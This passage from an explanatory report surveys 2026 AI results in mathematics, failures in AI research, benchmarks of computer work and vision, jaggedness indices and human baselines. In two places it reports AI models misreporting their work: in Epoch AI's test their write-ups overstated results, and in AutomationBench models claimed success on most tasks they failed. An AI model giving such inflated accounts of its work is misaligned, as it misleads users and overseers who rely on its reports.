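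Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later the same day. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that any method using only additions and multiplications needs at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

steps for an n × n table, where c is a constant. This eventually exceeds n², n³ and every other fixed power of n. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, it would overtake n² at n = 256 and n³ at about 134 million. The best known method takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, so the true number could still be vastly higher. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker result, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

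Experts describe the ideas in the proofs differently. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who runs an AI start-up, says in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that Claude's choice of tools would never have occurred to a human mathematician. But Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes both proofs as a difficult compression followed by diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used diagonalization in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain every endless sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such list, someone can write a sequence that differs from the first one in its first digit, from the second in its second, and so on.

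Fortnow adds that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases using a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a tool devised by the mathematician Volker Strassen. It settles one case by diagonalization and the other by a more routine argument. The proof uses almost no algebraic geometry, which a well-known research programme had aimed to use to separate the permanent from the determinant.

The two views are compatible if the originality lies in how known ideas were combined. Complexity theorists knew about diagonalization and Strassen's work, but in 47 years they had not put them together in this way. Boden would call this combining, and there is no reason to rank it low, since much admired human mathematics also combines known ideas. Shashua's view deserves somewhat less weight because he, unlike Fortnow, sells AI.

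According to NDTV, Anthropic credited an internal research model with the discovery in its notes and said that no human mathematician had checked the proof. People had chosen the problem, and Valiant's definitions were decades old.

Fortnow and Aaronson disagree about how far these ideas will go. The next target would be P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. For example, it is easy to check that 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one. Fortnow says the new proof offers no technique for ordinary computation, which can do more than add and multiply. He told readers in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect a solution soon. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT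 HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt in his bones that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. Fortnow gives a technical reason, while Aaronson extrapolates from a remarkable few weeks, though extrapolation has worked well lately.

### Long walks on a polytope

A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are furthest apart. A cube has a diameter of 3. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. The diameter matters because the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best use of limited resources, moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope.

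Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers then asked whether any polynomial limit holds, such as the square or the cube of the number of faces. OpenAI's system proved in November that none does. The result holds even if the walker may take some shortcuts, such as crossing a face of a cube diagonally in one step, which makes it possible to reach the opposite corner in two steps instead of three. On the new polytopes, the number of steps needed still exceeds any polynomial limit when each step can cross a face of many dimensions, provided that the number of dimensions grows slowly enough.

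Huiberts recalls that some experts expected the conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way, so the system did more than fill in the details of an answer everyone expected. The result has little practical use. Huiberts reports an AI model's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real simplex programs use tricks that the theory leaves out.

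People had tried to solve the problem by pooling their ideas. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration on it in 2010. He ran another in 2015 on the sunflower conjecture, which is about patterns in overlapping sets. OpenAI proved that conjecture on the same day.

It is much harder to tell how the system found the disproof. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the instructions it gave the model, or how much its researchers steered the work. Huiberts accepted the result because it came with a proof in Lean, and said she had not read the argument. The disproof is therefore strong evidence that a machine can produce an important new result, but it gives almost no evidence of whether the system worked as a mathematician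 would.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. If this hypothesis is true, it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628, which is 130 too many. Under the hypothesis, the error at a million can't be more than about 550, and for larger numbers this limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number.

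Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November after about six weeks of work with an unreleased version of Claude. His letter, which Zvi quotes at length, is the most detailed account of who contributed what for any of the four results. The work began with a method Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, with polynomials in place of whole numbers.

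Stepanov's method counts points by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every one of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, including repeats, so if the zero at each point is repeated ten times, there are at most ten points. But at a repeated zero the polynomial's slope is also zero, as with (x − 3)² at 3, and whole numbers have no slope. Alpöge compares the difficulty to differentiating whole numbers.

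Alpöge writes that he set the direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas that had already worked together in a simplified version of the problem. This led the pair to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in a chain would imitate one repeat of a zero. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X, which means a thousand lifts for a count up to a million. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as the line that would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

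Alpöge supplied the strategy, and the machine supplied at least one step that he found astonishing. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude and is the only witness to most of the conversation. But he also had an obvious motive to exaggerate his own part in solving the most famous problem in mathematics, and he played it down instead.

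Readers disagree about how much of the mathematics is new, partly because the proof is so long. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that it is 17 million lines of Lean and that Alpöge admits he doesn't understand all of it. The number theorist Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing it in that state, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

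Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. He told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, that people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. The November proof looked "completely different" to him at first glance. Not Boring reports that Tao saw in it "the full power of modern developments on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry", two large bodies of theory that people built over several decades.

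Tao told Patel in March that mathematicians prize such problems because a solution should need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's account fits the second description. It may also fit the first, depending on what remains after people shorten the argument, which Alpöge expects to happen quickly. According to Zvi, Tao said about five weeks before the announcement that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and might be settled around 2050. He knew the problem very well, so his surprise is some evidence that the proof needed more than routine work.

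### Are the ideas new?

A skeptic could play down these results by saying that machines are good at finding counterexamples, which may take only a long search. Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, and the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said it was exactly the kind of thing he would expect AI to do. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reprints his explanation that there are very many polynomials and machines can easily check them all.

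The later results don't fit that view well, though it was reasonable in July. VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis are claims about infinitely many cases, so no single example could prove them. Even the invariant subspace counterexample couldn't be found by a computer going through a list, because the difficulty lies in proving that one infinite object has no invariant subspace. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, doubts that the distinction was ever sharp. In May he had suggested that AI successes might be rare, because an early one was a counterexample built from known mathematics. By September he had abandoned this view, remarking that probably 99% of all theorems use known mathematics.

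Some experts do report ideas they had never seen. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, read the paper that evening. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her messages, which describe a "completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction. She found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model's help to read it, and thought there might be a proof based on a more natural code. These were her first impressions, but she knew what people had already tried.

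A proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture combines old and new ideas in a more ordinary way. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that the researcher David Turturean built the AI system, gave it the problem and checked its results. The system found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. The proof relies on earlier papers by several mathematicians and adds a new inequality, which the system derived by pairing strings of 0s and 1s in an unusual way.

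The clearest statement that an AI supplied the new ideas comes from academics who weren't promoting their own model. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the shortest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's Astra. The three researchers checked the argument, then simplified it.

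Judged by what they produce, then, AI systems have had new and valuable mathematical ideas. There is much less evidence about how they reach those ideas, and even the published papers can be misleading. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs. Someone who read the paper to learn how the machine found the certified Lean proof could therefore have been studying a different proof.

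### An attack with a known price

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. If 128-bit protection becomes 64-bit protection, an attacker needs about 18 billion billion times fewer steps. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

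The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, or nearly $1,700 an hour. This is expensive labour, but a company could easily spend as much on a specialist's salary for a year without finding anything. The figure excludes the cost of training the model, just as a cryptographer's fee excludes the cost of a university education.

Nobody knows how many hours the human reviewers spent, so the figures don't show that Claude was more efficient. But they do weaken the argument that machine discoveries cost so much that they must be brute force. The same two figures for the polynomial Hirsch disproof would be useful.

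### Failures in AI research

AI systems have done much worse on some research into AI itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. A score of 100% means a gain equal to the human method's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and Claude Fable 5 scored 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are poor evidence of invention.

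*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Although two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, the contrast between competent engineering and unacceptable conclusions is still informative, because a system that couldn't write the code would have failed much earlier.

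Part of the reason for these failures is probably that the companies' unreleased models are stronger. But in July Alpöge thanked a model called Fable for the Jacobian counterexample, and it was apparently the same Claude Fable 5 that reached only 2% in Epoch AI's test. The same system could evidently settle a famous question in algebra and get almost nowhere with one about training neural networks, a subject on which it must have read thousands of papers. The ability looks much less impressive when judged by its range than when judged by a list of theorems.

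### Creativity tests and research ideas

Psychologists measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas, with short tasks that suit language models. In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible, and a program scores how far apart the words are in meaning. "Cat, algebra, glacier" would score much better than "cat, dog, rabbit". *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026) compared several models with 100,000 people. The best models beat the average person but fell short of the most creative people. The models were a few generations old by the time the study appeared, so the ranking may have changed.

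As with the brick test, a high score is weak evidence of research ability. A person has to search memory for an unexpected word, while a model has been trained on how words relate to one another, which is close to what the program measures. The task also has no penalty for ideas that lead nowhere, as most research ideas do.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested something closer to research in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited more than 100 researchers in language technology to write or judge proposals, without telling the judges which ones came from a model. The judges rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated were distinct.

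*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), by the same group, tested what happened when people carried out the proposals. Each of 43 researchers took a randomly assigned idea, spent over 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Reviewers scored the papers without knowing which ideas came from the machine. Compared with the scores for the proposals, the machine's ideas dropped much further than the human ones. The machine's lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

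This result is a reason for caution about any study that judges ideas without testing them. A proposal can seem original because nobody has tried it, and sometimes nobody has tried it because people in the field can tell that it won't work, an ability Gowers calls a "nose". The machine's ideas came from a 2024 model, so the result doesn't show that current models lack this ability, but Epoch AI found a similar weakness in a 2026 test.

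### Checking, attempts and ready-made questions

The simplest explanation for this pattern is the cost of checking. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If a proof checker can reject every mistake for a few cents, the system will almost certainly end up with a correct proof without anyone having to read the failed ones.

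Now suppose a tired human expert judges the attempts and wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones. About 5 of the 500 answers will be right, but the expert will also accept around 25 wrong ones. Most of the accepted answers will be wrong, even though the system is just as able as before. Tao's "cleverness" depends on strict checking, so it stops working in cases like this. In AI research, each check can also mean training a network, so a system can make far fewer attempts.

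Making answers easy to check isn't enough by itself. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it received before the October release. If all 372 solutions came from that set, it must have attempted more than 3,720 problems. This is hardly a criticism, since a mathematician who solved one in ten major open problems would be extraordinary. But we can't estimate how likely the system is to solve the next problem from a list of its published successes alone. Epoch AI's task also had a definite score that the models could have used to reject bad ideas, but they still didn't find a good one.

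The mathematician's contribution may be to pose the problem. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) quotes the Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov as saying that AI solves problems people have already posed, and that nobody yet knows whether it can formulate its own. All four of the famous results support his point. Riemann, Hirsch and Valiant had stated their conjectures precisely, and generations of mathematicians had established that they were worth working on. A system given such a problem can skip one of the hardest parts of research, which is finding a precise question worth answering.

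But the line between posing a question and answering it is less clear than this suggests, as matrix multiplication shows. When the sides of two square tables of numbers double in length, the method taught at school needs about eight times as many steps to multiply them. Strassen reduced this figure to seven in the late 1960s, and many experts were confident that it could come arbitrarily close to four. According to Aaronson, OpenAI's system found a method in October that lowers the figure to about 4.76, then proved in November that no method can do better as the tables keep growing. People had asked how fast matrix multiplication could be, but few if any of them had expected this answer.

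A lack of ready-made questions also doesn't explain the failures in AI research, since Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues supplied the questions there too. A better test of Khokhlov's doubt would be whether a machine, without being asked, can state a new conjecture that mathematicians then choose to spend years on. But machines now settle conjectures so fast that one might settle it before mathematicians had the chance.

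## Where do machines exceed people, and where do they fall short?

In intellectual work outside mathematics and AI research, machines are far ahead of people in some domains and far behind in others, and this is changing quickly. Several weaknesses documented in 2025 had disappeared by the autumn of 2026, so a claim that machines can't do something should include a date as well as a score.

A comparison between machines and people also needs to name the system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and points out that abilities spread across several systems don't all belong to any one of them. For instance, a stronger unreleased model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, and Astra formalised and checked it.

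### Old advantages

ENIAC, an electronic computer unveiled by the US Army in 1946, could do about 5,000 additions a second. A person who needs two seconds for each addition would take nearly three hours to do as many. Machines later surpassed people at exact storage and search. A memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold the text of about a million novels, and a library catalogue can find every book by one author among millions of records in less than a second.

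Language models run on hardware that does exact arithmetic, but they did not automatically inherit these strengths because they answer by predicting words. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) recall in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that GPT-3, a model from 2020, was unreliable at simple sums.

Models have recently become better at exact recall. In one test, a model must pick out the right one of eight similar passages hidden in a very long text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 96.3% on texts of half a million to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person would need about fifty hours just to read a million-token text.

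### Recent advantages

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, say that language models know about far more subjects than any individual. One measure of this is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. The best models gained 30 percentage points on it in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, so its score partly reflects an ability to look things up. No single person could do better on the whole exam, though a large enough team of specialists might, and a specialist may still know more about one field.

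Machines caught up in competition mathematics in about two years. The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that Google's AI scored 28 points in 2024, enough for silver, and 35 within the contest's time limit in 2025, enough for gold. A few pupils still scored higher in 2025. Since then, AI systems have proved theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and Astra has scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

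Weather forecasting is a useful case because forecasts can be checked against the actual weather a few days later. In her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell credits large AI systems with contributing to major improvements in forecasting. This is a weaker claim than saying that machines forecast better than people, since forecasters have relied on computer models for decades.

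### Computer work

By the middle of 2026, machines had passed people on short computer tasks. The original version of the OSWorld benchmark tests agents that look at the screen, move the pointer and type, much as an office worker does. A typical task takes a person about two minutes, and people complete 72.4% of the tasks. DevStyleR reported a score of 75.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 83.5%.

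AI agents did much worse on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One is to file an expense claim. The agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, respond to a new email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent tested, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

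The same agent had a partial score of 54.8%. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, each task has about 27 weighted checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent satisfies, while completing a task requires satisfying all of them. Astra's much-quoted 72.6% is a partial score, not the share of tasks it completed, and it covers only the tasks that work without internet access.

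Steel.dev lists a partial score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and says it completed 41.7% of tasks, although Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. If the model had an independent 77.9% chance of satisfying each of a task's 27 checkpoints, it would finish fewer than one task in 800 (0.779²⁷ is about 0.0012). It finished far more than that, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. An employer could give such an agent only the tasks it does well, if someone could tell in advance which ones they were.

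Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, tested office workflows in which the agent sends commands directly to business software. In one task, two meetings clash. The agent has to find the company's rules on priority in a spreadsheet, reschedule the right meeting and tell colleagues in a chat channel. There is no partial credit, because businesses don't want half-finished workflows. Scores have risen very quickly on both benchmarks:

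| Benchmark | Best in first published results | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Best in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2 (partial score) | 54.8% (June) | 72.6% | 89.3% |
| AutomationBench (completed tasks) | 9.9% (April) | 41.4% | 53.9% |

The November figures are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which compares five models. Fable 5.2 leads on OSWorld, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AutomationBench. The three OSWorld figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers the full set of tasks, the second covers the offline subset, and the third covers the offline subset of a newer version of the benchmark.

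These percentages don't measure how close agents are to people, because Shepard and Salimans made a task harder whenever the models of the time found it too easy. They added irrelevant records, misleading names and rules that override other rules, and a tired office worker would probably fall for some of these too. On simple workflows without such traps, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, scored 97%. Astra was also faster than people in OpenAI's simulation, taking roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld task, less than half the median time for a skilled person.

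XLANG Lab found that agents seldom had trouble with clicking or writing code. More often, they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, or skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Shepard and Salimans found that the model reported success in 72% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, whereas a person who leaves a job half done usually knows it. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, since they finish far more of the tasks, and OpenAI says Astra is better at asking a question when the answer could change the result.

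### Seeing

Reading an analog clock became a standard example of an easy task that AI can't do. In ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, models must say whether a clock shows a possible time and, if so, what time it is. Further questions involve adding hours, changing time zones or turning a hand by a given angle. According to Stanford HAI's April 2026 report, the best model scored 50.1% and people scored 90.1%. synthsentience's *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* traces many of the errors to the short hour hand. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the label, but often misread it when they have to extend its line across a gap.

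This deficit may have shrunk since April. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to read the time on hundreds of computer-generated clocks. The researchers probably wouldn't have relied on the models if they thought the readings were wrong half the time. This is only a hint, and the 50.1% figure still comes from the latest direct comparison with people.

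There is conflicting evidence on how well machines see in general. The survey *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (September 2026) found that Astra matched people at reasoning about flat layouts and was near or above them at reading text in images. Astra and five rival models also counted objects well, but had more room to improve on visual logic puzzles. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) reported much weaker results, with best scores of 45.3% for recognising the content of text and 50.0% for visual reasoning. Before Astra was added, eight models had each been tested three times, and on 61.8% of the counting questions no model was ever right.

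The choice of pictures probably explains much of this disagreement, since a benchmark is most useful to researchers when current models can't yet do well on it. Models seem to interpret pictures well enough for many ordinary purposes, but they fail on some kinds much more often than on others, and no simple rule predicts which.

Differences between models can also be larger than the difference between models and people. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) describes a test using eye charts whose symbols point in different directions. In their fast modes, GPT read 97.0% of the symbols correctly, Claude 76.3%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. Grok's score rose to 96.6% when it had more time to reason. Through its programming interface, Claude scored 98.6% with full instructions and 50.1% with shorter ones. A claim about whether "AI" can read an eye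 chart therefore needs to specify the model, its settings and its instructions.

### Learning on the job and working by hand

The best models now learn quickly within a single session. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the goal and the rules. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

Models still fall short at learning a job over several weeks, because developers freeze their parameters after training. OpenAI has built a partial substitute into Codex, its programming tool. When Astra's working memory fills up, it can keep notes and search its earlier work. Notes can record which repair failed, but they are a poorer substitute for skills that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days, but a model can do that without getting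 better at the job as an apprentice does.

Manual work is probably where machines are furthest behind. Factory robots have long beaten people at repeating one movement, but plumbing, cleaning and nursing involve a different room, object or body each time. Progress in simulation has been fast, with Anthropic's score on the RoboDojo Sim robotics test rising from 27.6% with Fable 5.1 to 64.9% with Fable 5.2. But simulations leave out details that programmers didn't think to add, such as a greasy cup handle, so these scores may not carry over to a real kitchen. Driving is a partial exception, since driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities.

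### Why the pattern looks like this

Most of the machines' advantages come from how they work. Their circuits switch millions of times faster than nerve cells fire, and their stored files don't fade with time. Developers can copy a trained model, as Gubrud foresaw, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can direct more than a thousand subordinate agents on one project.

Training data matters just as much. The internet has an enormous amount of text and code, and computers can check practice answers in mathematics and programming automatically. Very few people write down how hard they grip a wet glass, so a robot has to collect that kind of data by handling real objects in real time and breaking some of them.

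Even plentiful data can be lopsided. The study that used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 as clock readers also asked image generators to draw clocks showing many different times. About half of the readable clocks from Flux.2 and Gemini Nano Banana showed 10:10. Watch advertisements nearly always show that time, so it is probably very common in the generators' training images.

Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes another consequence of this kind of training. People who are good at one skill are often good at similar ones, but Mitchell says this isn't true of AI. In 2025, when researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that some of the fruit was rather small, every model they tested did substantially worse. Newer models may do better.

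Mitchell's claim is compatible with the strong correlations between benchmarks that Ilić and Gignac and others found. Those correlations show that a model with a high average on one benchmark tends to have a high average on another. They don't show whether a model that answers one question correctly will also correctly answer a reworded version of it, which is what an employer usually needs to know.

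Davis's warning about human tests also applies to hiring. Prunty and colleagues note that employers look at applicants' specialist skills and take basic abilities, such as perception and communication, for granted. Assessing a machine the same way may miss a weakness in these basic abilities that causes it to fail.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could rival adults at draughts and on intelligence tests, but lacked the perception and movement of a one-year-old child. This pattern, in which tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines and vice versa, became known as Moravec's paradox.

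Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to build elaborate brain circuits for these tasks. People don't notice how much computation these circuits perform because using them is effortless. Abstract reasoning may be only about a hundred thousand years old. On this view, long division is a simple task that seems hard only because human brains are poorly equipped for it.

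Sceptics object that the pattern may reflect the tasks researchers chose to study. Suppose difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unrelated, and 100 tasks divide evenly into four groups. Twenty-five are easy for both, such as telling whether a light is on, and researchers rarely write papers about them. Another 25 are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices, and few researchers work on them for long. The remaining 50 are each easy for one and hard for the other. Anyone who looked only at those 50 would conclude that machines are good at exactly what people are bad at.

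Some evidence supports the objection. Morris and colleagues cite a 2023 study of office work by Dell'Acqua and others, in which how hard a task was for people did not correlate with whether AI could do it. Moravec's paradox would predict that AI does better on the tasks people find harder. But the study didn't include manual work, where the paradox has always been most convincing.

Evolutionary age is also an unreliable guide to what is hard for machines. Recognising objects is a very old ability, yet Astra now outperforms specialised programs at finding and outlining objects in pictures. Language is recent, but machines could not hold a good conversation until the 2020s. The supply of training data fits both cases better, because the breakthroughs came once developers could train large networks on huge collections of pictures and text. The two explanations are related, however, because people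 rarely write down how they do what evolution made effortless, so there is often the least data on the oldest skills.

### DeepMind's jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues proposed a way to measure how uneven a system's abilities are. They first express each score as its distance from the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the model's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. They then cap z at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across n tasks:

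J = √(((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (zₙ − z̄)²) / n),

where z̄ is their average. Their example uses a school mathematics contest, AIME 2025, and a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

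Gemini 2.5 Pro would be in roughly the top 3% of the contestants but the bottom 16% at the puzzles. With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the z-scores, which is about 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82). The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less jagged because it improved more on the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker.

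Two tasks can't show how uneven a model's abilities are overall, and Morris and colleagues offer them only to illustrate the method. The finding of a visual deficit is also out of date, since Astra scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, about 1.5 standard deviations above the human average.

The two human averages come from different groups. The contestants are pupils good enough at mathematics to qualify, and Morris and colleagues treat them as experts, while the puzzle-solvers were ordinary adults. If ordinary adults averaged 1 out of 15 in the contest, with a standard deviation of 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score would be 8.1, capped at 3, and its index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 without any change in the model.

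The tests also affect the result. A model with perfect scores on both would have z-scores of 2.50 on the contest and 1.57 on the puzzles, because the average person is closer to full marks on the puzzles than the average contestant is in the contest. Its index would be 0.47, although neither test would detect a weakness.

A model can have an index of zero and still be much better or worse than people, as long as it is ahead or behind by the same number of standard deviations on every task. The average z-score is therefore closer to the total reading of human-level intelligence, and the index is closer to the profile reading. Morris and colleagues accept that the index uses people as its baseline. Most people remember faces better than phone numbers, so a model with the same imbalance would count as smooth, and one that remembered both equally well would count as jagged. This makes the index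 a poor measure of how uneven a mind is in itself. It is better suited to predicting where a machine will surprise its users, who expect its strengths and weaknesses to resemble their own.

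## Which people set the human level, and under what conditions?

In its example of its jaggedness index, DeepMind uses a human average of 64.2% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. But two people who tried the benchmark's original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro's score of 75% is therefore above the human level by the first measure and well below it by the second. Part of the gap between the human scores may reflect differences between the two sets of puzzles, but two people can also be very unlike the average adult.

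The human level can vary even more between groups on a test of specialist knowledge. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions, each with four possible answers. An average adult would do little better than the 25% that guessing earns, and a graduate in another subject would probably do somewhat better. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts the average for experts in the relevant field at about 70%, and the best specialists would presumably score higher still. A model that scored 60% would be far ahead of the public but behind the experts. The choice of group matters much less for the best current models, since OpenAI reports a score of 96.0% for Astra.

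The conditions of a test also affect the human level. UK Biobank, a large British health study, gives volunteers two minutes for 13 reasoning questions, or about nine seconds each. Many of them would surely get more right in ten minutes. A calculator would raise people's scores in arithmetic, practice would raise them on almost any puzzle, and a cash prize might keep people from giving up. Researchers make similar choices for a model when they decide how long it may reason and which tools it may use.

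### Faults in published baselines

Researchers often take little care over these choices. According to Romero and colleagues, a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found widespread faults in published human baselines. Many samples were small or consisted of whoever was easy to recruit. People and models sometimes answered different sets of questions, and researchers often did not report how uncertain the human score was.

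Suppose a researcher tests five graduate students, who average 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points. With so small a sample, the true average for such students could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 89%. If a model scores 80%, the researcher can't tell whether it beats that average. Testing more graduate students would narrow the range, but they still wouldn't be representative of the general population.

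Giving the students and the model different questions can distort the comparison just as much. If the students answer the 50 easiest questions and the model answers all 500, the students' score will be too high for a fair comparison, however many students take part.

Better reporting would reveal most of these faults but wouldn't fix them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, tells developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. Under the standard, developers should also report any difference between the people's test and the model's, and those with no human baseline should explain why a comparison wouldn't be appropriate or feasible.

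### The people behind ARC-AGI-3

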